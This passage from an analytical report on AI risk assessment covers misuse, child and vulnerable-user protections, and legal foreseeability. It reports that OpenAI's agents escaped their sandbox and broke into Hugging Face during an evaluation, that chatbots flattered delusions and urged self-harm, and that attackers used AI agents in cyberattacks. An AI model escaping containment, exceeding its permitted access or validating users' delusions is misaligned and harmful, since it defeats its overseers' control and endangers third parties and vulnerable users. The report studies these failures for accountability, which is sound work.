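Volunteers also differ from attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the difficulty of imitating threat actors among the main problems in managing misuse. A company may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and a fully realistic imitation could be dangerous or unethical. Someone paid to take part in a study for a few weeks may give up much sooner than a person who has planned an attack for a year. But volunteers have a safe laboratory and do not have to hide what they are doing, so a study could also overestimate what real attackers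 can do.

### Matching the skill of the misuser

In most tests of dangerous capabilities, staff give the model a set of tasks and score its answers, without using volunteers. The results depend on how well staff bring out what the model can do (elicitation), so clumsy prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers might, for instance, give the model more computing time, connect it to tools or fine-tune it, which means training it further for the task. The UK's AI Security Institute gives its own testers an elicitation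 checklist that covers prompts, outside tools and the software that lets a model act as an agent.

The requirement for state-of-the-art methods means that a developer can't rely on a novice's prompts for the test, even if the attacker it assumes is a novice. The study of computer tasks shows why this matters. The models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Novices may improve with practice or copy prompts from someone more skilled, and a test based on their current skill would then understate the danger.

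"Match" is the more difficult part because the developer's description of the attacker determines both what the test involves and how much it costs. A developer whose scenario involves a lone student can reasonably test with modest tools and a small budget, but one whose scenario involves a state would have to spend far more. A company that describes only weak attackers therefore gets a cheaper test that its model is more likely to pass.

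Companies also need to make an assumption about the attacker's skill at defeating safeguards, which is different from skill at making a weapon. Meta bases this assumption on how it will release the model. If people can reach the model only through its services, Meta assumes competent adversaries who use the best available methods to get around refusals. If it publishes the weights, it assumes adversaries who can retrain the model. A novice in biology may not be an expert in either technique, but can use a method that somebody else has posted online.

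An attacker's persistence also matters. To illustrate its standards for biological risk, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a particular set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks. If a model only just meets the 40% standard and an attacker makes three independent attempts, the chance that the model blocks all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%.

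Forty percent sounds like a real obstacle for someone who asks once but a small delay for someone who keeps trying, and none of the four companies includes persistence in its definition of an attacker. However, real attempts are not independent, and one unsafe answer is a long way from a weapon. Meta also relies on other evidence and says it may raise the figures for more capable models.

### When the model supplies the skill

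All of these definitions assume that the attacker contributes something to the attack, which is becoming a less useful assumption for cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

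Under the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. The attacker then needs no technical background, just a goal and a way past the safeguards. It is therefore more useful to ask how many people can get access to the model and how closely the company watches them than whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

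In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The breach took place in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity evaluation. No malicious outsider had told the agents to do this, so describing novices, experts or criminal gangs better would not have helped OpenAI foresee it.

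## Children and other vulnerable users

Safety frameworks describe people by the harm they could do to others, but risk assessments also need to cover users whom a chatbot could harm, such as a fourteen-year-old who asks it how to eat less or an adult who hasn't slept for three nights. Guide 51 already advises designers to consider vulnerable groups, meaning people more exposed to harm than the average user because of their age, health, disability or circumstances. To follow this advice, a developer must first decide whether such people count as its users.

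### Intended, likely and known users

Laws on children may count them as users of a product if the company intends the product for them, if they are likely to use it, or if the company knows that a particular user is a child.

Children are likely to use a popular general chatbot even if the company that sells it intends it for adults, advertises it only to them and asks for a date of birth at sign-up. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside review from October 2026, cites a survey in which 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT. The company may not know that a particular user is a child, because a twelve-year-old can enter a false date of birth.

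A company defines its product's intended users, as it does the intended uses. It can also limit what it knows about users by asking few questions, but it has much less control over who is likely to use the product.

| Law | When a child counts | Age | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Children are likely to use the service | Under 18 | The provider must assess and reduce risks to children |
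| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | The company directs the service to children, or actually knows that a user is a child | Under 13 | The company needs a parent's consent to collect the child's data |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | The operator knows that the user is a minor | Under 18 | The operator must give reminders and limit sexual content |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(9) | A high-risk system, given its intended purpose, is likely to affect children badly | Under 18 | The provider must consider this in its risk management |

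The British law's test is a procedure called the children's access assessment. A provider first asks whether children can access the service. It may conclude that they can't only if it verifies or estimates users' ages well enough that children normally can't get in. Otherwise, it asks whether a significant number of children use the service or whether the service is of a kind likely to attract them. The provider must judge actual use by evidence of who uses the service, not by whom it was meant for, so terms of service that restrict a product to adults don't show that children aren't using it. As passed in 2023, however, the act covers search services and services on which users share content, so a chatbot that offers neither search nor content sharing could fall outside it.

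To decide whether a service is "directed to children" under COPPA, the Federal Trade Commission considers the company's intent as well as the service's subject matter, animated characters, advertising and evidence about its real audience. A general chatbot usually doesn't meet that test, so COPPA applies only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. This gives companies a reason to set their minimum age at 13 and avoid checking closely whether younger children use the service. COPPA also protects children's data rather than regulating what a chatbot tells them, so a company could comply fully even if its chatbot gave a ten-year-old terrible advice.

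SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates conversations with chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. This may or may not include general assistants. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. For users of all ages, operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services.

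Another Californian law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, will make it harder for companies to claim they did not know a user's age range. As signed in October 2025, it requires app developers to request the age range from the device's operating system starting in January 2027, and treats developers that receive this information as knowing the user's age range.

*It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The group wants Congress to impose a duty to prevent "reasonably foreseeable harms to minors", with published test results. Like the British test, such a duty would cover children whom a company neither wanted as users nor knew about. It would also raise the familiar problem of how broadly to describe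 a harm.

### Which vulnerabilities the AI Act names

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, whether or not the systems are high-risk. Article 9(9) requires providers of high-risk systems to consider vulnerable people during risk management.

For the prohibition to apply, a system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm to that person or someone else, or be reasonably likely to do so. A chatbot that talks lonely pensioners into handing over their savings would be a fairly clear case if it exploited weaknesses that come with old age.

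Because an effect is enough, a provider can't defend itself by showing that it meant no harm. How far this goes is arguable, since "exploits" suggests more than an accident. A company whose chatbot flatters everyone equally might say it exploits nobody in particular, even if the flattery harms teenagers most.

The list also omits grief, exhaustion and passing mental health crises. A passing crisis may not count as a disability, because a recital takes the meaning of disability from the EU's accessibility directive, which refers to long-term impairments. Someone with chronic schizophrenia probably qualifies, but someone in a first manic episode may not. The term "social situation" doesn't help much either. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission says loneliness is generally not a specific social or economic situation because it can affect anybody, and suggests that the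 separate ban on manipulative techniques might apply instead.

Article 9(9) names only people under 18 but adds "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". Article 3 defines dozens of terms but not "vulnerable groups", so a provider could include people in crisis or decide that it isn't appropriate to do so. The rule is also broader than the prohibition in that it covers people whom a system affects as well as those who use it. For example, it covers a fifteen-year-old whose teacher uses a system to mark exams.

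But the provider has to judge the impact "in view of its intended purpose". If the provider coherently restricts a high-risk system to adults, a child's use of it falls under foreseeable misuse in Article 9(2), not under Article 9(9). Chatbots for companionship or general advice are usually not high-risk, in which case neither provision applies, so the duty to consider children does not cover many of the products that children talk to. Even for high-risk systems, the duty will not begin until December 2027.

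### Age limits and age prediction

Companies have taken two approaches to minors. Some exclude them, and others let teenagers in and give them a restricted version.

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18 and to confirm this at sign-up. In late 2025 it described classifiers that flag users who mention being younger, and it disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It allows other companies to build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence.

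OpenAI, Google and Meta let teenagers use their chatbots. Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025 through accounts that parents manage. Meta sets a minimum age of 13 for its assistant, but in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. The suspension also covered people who had given an adult's birthday but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers.

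OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI showed drafts of these principles to the American Psychological Association and other experts before publishing them. Under these principles, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

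OpenAI identifies users it suspects are under 18 with a machine-learning model it introduced in January 2026. The model estimates age from the account's age, when the person is active, how they use the product, what they talk about and their stated age. OpenAI said at the time that it would default to the under-18 version when unsure, and that adults misjudged as minors could prove their age.

This default works only if the system flags a user's age as uncertain. The institute's testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged the claim. Test accounts have artificial histories, and some signals might need weeks of ordinary use to build up. But that does not easily explain why a plain statement of age had no effect, since stated age is one of the signals.

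The result also shows a gap in laws that depend on whether a company knows a user's age. A company might argue that it doesn't "know" the age if the user typed it to a chatbot and no employee read it. A court could also decide that a statement stored on the company's servers and acknowledged by its own product counts as knowledge. If the court accepted the company's argument, the company would have a reason to keep its chatbot separate from its age system.

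### What the tests measure

OpenAI was slow to test how its models respond to users in distress, but the results improved quickly once it did. An October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. On deliberately difficult prompts about mental health, the August version of GPT-5, which people were already using, gave acceptable answers 27.3% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the October version. For emotional reliance, OpenAI reported a rise from 50.7% to 97.6%.

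Separate tests for minors came later, first appearing in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT. Staff took some of the hardest examples from real use, added adversarial ones, and measured how often the model's answers met the standards for teenagers. In another set of tests, a simulated user held a long conversation with the model and adapted to its answers, and the score was the share of the model's messages that broke no safety policy.

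| Test | Previous model (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18: age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Under 18: sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Under 18: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Under 18: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Under 18: self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Under 18: gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Long conversations: mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
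| Long conversations: emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Long conversations: self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

These rates come from hard cases, and OpenAI warns against reading them as error rates in ordinary use. Still, almost one in five answers to the hard prompts on eating disorders fell short of the company's own standard for teenagers.

The fall in the last row was statistically significant. It also looks smaller than it is, because the score counts messages and a distressed person reads a whole conversation. In a conversation with twenty replies, a rate of 90.1% means about two bad replies on average, up from 0.7 at the old rate. If each reply failed independently, the chance of getting through all twenty without a bad one would be

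0.901^20 ≈ 12%, compared with 0.967^20 ≈ 51% for the previous model.

Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true chance of a conversation without failures is likely to be higher. OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users. A trial with real users has advantages over a simulation, but people at risk of suicide are a small fraction of users, so the trial would have to be very large to detect a change among them.

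The next month's model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for minors and all three kinds of long conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran the tests for minors "with U18 protections in place", so they measure what happens once the system has recognised a teenager, but not how often it recognises one. Suppose the protections work in 90% of hard cases, the adult rules work in 70%, and age prediction identifies half of all minors. Teenagers as a whole would then get an acceptable answer in 80% of hard cases, while the system card would report 90%.

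The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the whole product from outside. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, using the same ones on the same kinds of teen accounts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, but in mental health conversations it failed to make more than one in four of the referrals to crisis help that the institute thought necessary. Parents got no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts.

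The chatbot scored 98.7% on self-harm in OpenAI's own test but did badly in the institute's, which measured something different. OpenAI's test checks that an answer contains nothing the company's policy disallows, while the institute checked whether the chatbot referred the user to help. A sympathetic reply that never mentions a hotline or a trusted adult could pass the first test and fail the second. The results are compatible, but a parent who saw only OpenAI's score might expect the chatbot to make the referral. The institute takes funding from industry, including the makers of some products it reviews, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

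*Protecting the well-being of users* describes how Anthropic tests its models with single artificial prompts about suicide and self-harm. The prompts fall into three groups: clearly concerning requests, harmless ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Without the harmless prompts, a model could earn a perfect score by refusing to discuss suicide at all. Anthropic also tests longer conversations and audits its models for encouraging delusions. One of its later system cards includes separate tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating.

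In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt in its own app. In September, it again found that the app's system prompt improved how the next version, Mythos 5.1, handled harmful requests.

Changing the instructions is a quick and sensible fix, but it protects only people who use Anthropic's app. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave those instructions out. Anthropic's app is for adults, so minors who are allowed to use its models do so through other companies' products, which don't automatically include the fix.

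Developers keep adding tests, but these still cover a narrow choice of groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, adds one called MentalHealthBench to the simulated conversations and the tests for minors. OpenAI's August card has no separate test for older people with dementia, adults with intellectual disabilities, gambling addicts or people living with an abusive partner. It also has none for children under 13, because the standards behind the tests are for teenagers, though some younger children use ChatGPT even though they aren't allowed an account.

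### An adult who becomes vulnerable

Unlike age, a user's mental health can change over the course of using a chatbot. For example, a 45-year-old accountant with no history of mental illness might use a chatbot for spreadsheets, then begin talking to it at night when he is sleeping badly after a divorce. He mentions a pattern in his bank statements, and the chatbot calls this a sharp observation. Three weeks later, he believes the bank is sending him messages and is about to quit his job to decode them.

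He was an intended user from the first day. A developer with enough customers should also expect some of them to go through something like this. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports the company's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The developer could not have told this man apart from other users at sign-up, but by the end of the three weeks his messages would have worried any friend who read them.

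The laws mostly don't cover this user. He is an adult, and SB 243's protocol applies to him only if the conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. His divorce is unlikely to count as a social situation under Article 5(1)(b), and a month-long episode is unlikely to count as a disability. Article 9(9) would allow a provider to treat him as part of a vulnerable group, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which general chatbots normally aren't. Guide 51 fits his case better because it covers vulnerable people without a closed list of causes. A developer that follows it would write a scenario about an ordinary user whose condition changes.

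Testing such a scenario takes a long conversation, because almost every message in it is harmless when read alone. *The Psychogenic Machine*, a 2025 study by Au Yeung and colleagues, tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. The models offered some safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the user's delusion and harmful plans were implicit than when they were stated openly. Those models are now old, but the finding about implicit signs applies to the accountant, because he never says he is ill.

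A scripted simulated user also gets worse on schedule whatever the model answers, so the test can't show whether a better reply on the fourth night would have changed what happened on the fifth. OpenAI's simulated users react to the model, which is closer to the real danger, but even these tests may start too late. If a test begins with a user who already sounds unwell, it leaves out the weeks in which the chatbot helped make him unwell.

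After release, the developer needs a way to connect a user's conversations from different nights. OpenAI's safeguard for this, safety context, combines warning signs from separate conversations. The company tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, but a delusion about a bank may not look like a similar danger to life until very late. OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user seems to need support. That could help the accountant if he chose someone while he was well.

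### What protection costs everyone else

Civil libertarians object that a company must restrict or monitor everybody to protect a minority it can't identify. For example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and age-prediction software identifies 90% of them but mistakes 10% of adults for minors. It then puts 90 minors and 90 adults into the restricted version. If the company adjusts the software to identify 98% of minors, and this raises the mistakes to 25% of adults, it protects eight more minors and restricts 135 more adults.

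An adult in that position can prove their age only by handing over a document or a picture of their face. A thief could steal either, and some people don't have the document or don't want either connected to their private conversations. The prediction itself relies on what people talk about and when. Detecting distress in adults is more intrusive, because a system has to follow everyone's conversations over weeks to notice a decline like the accountant's. Alerts can also do harm when the person who receives them is the source of the danger. A teenager who is afraid of a violent father may stop asking for help if the chatbot might tell him.

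Strict rules may also just move people to other products. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may drift towards chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. The group therefore wants the law to bind every company, though a critic could instead doubt that limits on the best-known products do much good.

Many protections don't require anyone to know who the user is. OpenAI's rule against encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships and SB 243's suicide protocol both apply to users of every age. Healthy adults lose nothing of value if a chatbot doesn't praise users for stopping their medication or tell them that their bank is sending them signals. Developers can test for this kind of behaviour with vulnerable users in mind and apply the resulting protections to everyone, without checking ages or keeping records of past conversations.

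This doesn't work where adults have good reason to want material that children shouldn't see, such as graphic fiction or frank information about drugs. A company then has to choose between refusing adults, exposing some children and checking ages. If it checks ages, it can make the check less intrusive by asking for proof only when someone wants that material, and by using an outside service that confirms the person is over 18 without passing on their name or date of birth.

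Tracking a person's state of mind over several weeks is harder to defend in this way, because the accountant would never ask for such a service when he needed it. Letting adults opt in beforehand, as with a trusted contact, respects their privacy but will miss most people who never imagined needing it. A developer could accept missing them and put more effort into how the model behaves within a single conversation. In the accountant's case, the developer would start by fixing the compliment about his bank statements.

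## What counts as evidence that a use was foreseeable

Suppose the accountant who believed his bank was sending him messages quits his job and sues the chatbot's developer. The company replies that nobody could have expected its product to encourage such a belief. He needs evidence, available before he became ill, that a reasonable company would have thought of the danger. He doesn't have to prove that anyone at this company did.

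A developer needs the same kind of evidence earlier, when it decides which uses to include in a risk assessment.

### Six kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence that people will use a product in a certain way is that they have already done so. Other evidence requires further assumptions, for instance that a rival's customers resemble the developer's own. The table gives a rough ranking of the kinds of evidence, using the example of a chatbot that praises a user for stopping his medication.

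| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own records | A user's sister complained to the help centre about such a reply | Whether it was an isolated case |
| Incidents with similar products | A newspaper reported that a rival's chatbot did this | Whether the two products are similar enough |
| Usage studies | Many people ask the chatbot about their medication | Whether the answers harm anyone |
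| Red-team findings | A tester who pretended to be manic got such a reply | Whether real users would write similar messages |
| Expert forecasts | Psychiatrists warned that this would happen | Whether the experts had good grounds |
| Inference from what the model can do | The model can discuss medication and tends to agree with users | Whether anyone would use it this way |

The developer's records are the first evidence to consider because they can show both that a use occurred and that the company knew about it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman identified as Doe, who says ChatGPT worsened a user's delusions. She alleges that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the user's account. If this is true, OpenAI would struggle to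 argue that further harm by that user was unforeseeable.

A company that stores billions of messages has a record of almost every use imaginable. A lawyer who finds one alarming chat among them after a death hasn't shown that a reasonable company would have found it before the death. A complaint or an automatic warning is better evidence, because it drew someone's attention to the problem or should have.

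The same event can be stronger evidence of foreseeability against one company than against another. In 2024 the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III, sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his suicide. Several states then began investigating the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuit put Character.AI on notice about its own product and other makers of companion chatbots on notice about theirs, but the maker of a general assistant could argue that its product was too different from a companion chatbot.

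Red-team findings are weaker evidence of foreseeable use than usage studies, because testers are paid to find faults and may write prompts that no customer would. Volunteers in uplift studies may also write such prompts. But a red-team report can hurt a company more in court than a usage study, because it proves that someone at the company saw the product fail.

Forecasts are most useful when people can check them later. Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, gives an example in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored about 80% in early 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. Meserole concludes that the models' cyber capabilities "should not have come as a surprise".

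The Forum represents large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so those companies would find it awkward to tell a court that the capabilities surprised them. However, forecasting a capability does not show who will use it or how.

Inference from capability ranks last because a general-purpose model can do so many things that calling them all foreseeable would make the term useless. For a new and very dangerous capability, though, it may be the only evidence available before the first disaster, and a developer can't reasonably wait for better evidence.

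### The Code of Practice as a checklist

The EU's Code of Practice tells developers where to look for most of this evidence. Measure 3.1 of the European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter covers "model-independent information", which a developer can gather without testing its model. The examples include:

- web searches and literature reviews;
- analyses of other models on the market;
- historical incident data and incident databases;
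- forecasts of general trends;
- interviews with experts, or expert panels;
- interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people, for example about effects on vulnerable groups.

Consulting vulnerable groups can reveal uses that experts miss. A psychiatrist may know how often patients stop taking a drug, but a patient can say what they would type to a chatbot when they stop. A tester could turn that message into a test scenario.

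Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, holding frequent discussions with affected people, and watching public forums and social media for patterns of use. Developers can also track breaches of their usage restrictions and the incidents that follow. This is especially useful if a company relies on a ban, because it shows whether people obey it.

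A developer that builds its own product on a model has to monitor the model within that product. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The evaluators' findings are then evidence outside the developer's control.

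The Code offers both lists as examples, so a developer that omits one method hasn't necessarily broken its commitments. The lists also apply only to systemic risks, and the accountant's illness might not qualify. But someone could still use them to examine what a company did. If the company never consulted patients or read the complaints it received, that person could ask what it would probably have learned by doing so.

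### What developers know about their users

Developers have published a good deal about how people use their products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, including OpenAI's own economists, reports that 1.9% of a large sample of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even this small share amounts to roughly 340 million messages a week.

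Anthropic's 2025 study found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentage, which is a share of messages, but both make it hard for a developer to call personal advice an unexpected use of a general chatbot.

A usage study can also leave out the people a risk assessor most needs to know about. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18 and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary use, but they remove many children and criminals, so nobody could infer from the study that either group was small.

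The companies' reports on malicious use partly fill the second gap. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began public reporting in February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding tool in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the tool against about 30 targets, with the AI carrying out most of the operation. Google reported the same month on malware that calls a language model during an attack.

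In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents for tasks ranging from reconnaissance to data theft. Less skilled criminals were also profiting, partly by selling ransomware written with AI.

Once a company has published such a report, its competitors have good reason to expect similar attacks through their own models. However, the reports don't show how common misuse is, because they include only what a company detected and chose to publish. A rising number of cases could mean more crime or better detection.

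OpenAI's most striking figure concerns suicide. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the number of people was about

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 a week.

By the same method, the 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania come to about 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are rare. But even if the true rate for suicidal planning were half the estimate, it would still amount to 600,000 people each week. At the original rate, a chatbot with a billion weekly users would have 1.5 million such users each week. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give the yearly number, since the same person may appear in many weeks.

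With numbers this large, a developer can't treat a suicidal user as an unforeseeable exception. The estimate shows the scale of the problem, but not whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 1.4% of American adults reported making a suicide plan during 2023, according to the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would therefore have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on them. Testing whether its replies make them better or worse requires other evidence, such as a comparison of similar users who received different replies.

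### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's parent company and its two founders in January 2026. The state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), a report from the AI news site Bot Mutiny. In October the state disclosed passages of the complaint that it had kept secret. They contain allegations, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on them by December.

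The newly public passages describe chats from 2025. Reuters reported that chatbots sometimes advised users to harm, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Kentucky does not give the ages of the users in these examples, though it says some were children (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*).

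The chats, if genuine, show what the product did, but they do not by themselves show that anyone at the company knew about it at the time. An email that a user allegedly sent to the help centre in March 2025 is better evidence of knowledge, because it would have given the company at least one direct warning in its own records from then on. The user reported that a chatbot had been aggressive and had told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

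The state also argues that the company should have expected children to use its chatbots. It says some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and it cites Disney's demand that the company remove Disney characters. This is strong evidence that children would use the product, whatever age the company stated in its terms. It doesn't show much about what would happen to them, but the 2024 lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death had already described one possible harm in detail.

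The state alleges that the characters would attract children, that an earlier lawsuit had described how a child could be harmed, and that a user had reported that a chatbot was still urging suicide. Together, these allegations make a much stronger case than any of them alone. If the state proves them all, the company will find it very hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The state would still have more to prove. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, and one email can't show how often its chatbots gave such replies. That frequency affects which precautions were reasonable.

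Some of the other material is weaker than it looks. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes a notice in which a coalition of state attorneys general says the company marketed its product "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The states are still trying to prove this, so the number of officials who signed the notice adds no evidence. On the other side, Oberoi tried the product in October 2026 and could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company had added safeguards by then, so the test is weak evidence of what users encountered in 2025.

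### California's complaint over the Hugging Face break-in

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. No outsider was directing the agents, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI should have expected them to leave the test. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the agents had been told to hack but had not been told to leave the test.

The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state's evidence, as reported by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, is a mixture of specific and general claims. These too are allegations:

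- OpenAI ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them.
- OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed, and it deliberately left out safeguards that it puts in its public products.
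- OpenAI had warned about AI-fuelled cyberattacks for almost ten years.

The warning signs from the weeks before the attack would be the best evidence that it was foreseeable, because they were recent and involved the same kind of failure. A company that has just seen its agents leave a sandbox should expect them to do so again.

The value of the more than 80 reported incidents as evidence depends on when they happened and what they involved. Incidents after July can't show what OpenAI could foresee in July. Some earlier ones might have been minor, such as an agent opening a file it should not have. If agents reached the internet in dozens of incidents before the attack, the state would have a very strong case on foreseeability.

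The ten years of warnings are the weakest evidence because they are general. A company may expect criminals to attack hospitals with AI without expecting its own test to result in an attack on another company. The state therefore benefits from describing the danger broadly, while OpenAI benefits from describing it narrowly.

OpenAI says it has investigated the problem openly, published technical findings and strengthened its safeguards. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), it also complains that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This is a fair objection to unequal treatment, but it may count against OpenAI on foreseeability. If every major developer had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have expected it too, but the remark does not count against OpenAI if they identified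 it only afterwards.

Foreseeability is also harder to establish when there is no human attacker. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy obscures what the people behind it intended and could foresee. They propose that courts examine the system's "predictive processing" as a proxy for foresight, without treating the system as a legal person. In this case, a court could examine how the models came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says the models reasoned that the platform might hold the answers to their test.

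Such records could help explain the attack, but a model's prediction during a test doesn't show that the company predicted the same thing beforehand. They would be better evidence against OpenAI if similar reasoning had appeared in earlier tests, where staff or a monitoring program could have noticed it.

A Californian law in force since January 2026 deals with part of this problem by preventing defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the law and how a nonprofit relied on it in an earlier lawsuit over the same break-in. OpenAI calls that lawsuit "completely without merit". The law rules out one defence, but it does not establish that the attack was foreseeable.

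### How hindsight distorts the evidence

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking volunteers about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. One group decided beforehand whether the city should take the precaution, and 24% said it should. Another group learned that the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed. This group had much the same evidence about the risk, but 57% found the city negligent.

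A third group received the same account of the flood and a warning about hindsight. The warning made no significant difference, so telling jurors to ignore what they know is probably not enough.

Hindsight has the same effect when the danger is a person. LaBine and LaBine (1996) gave participants accounts of a therapist treating a potentially violent patient that differed only in the ending. Participants who read that the patient became violent thought the violence more foreseeable and the therapist's decisions less reasonable. A court that reads a chatbot's conversations with a user who later killed someone would be similarly tempted to judge the killing more foreseeable than it was.

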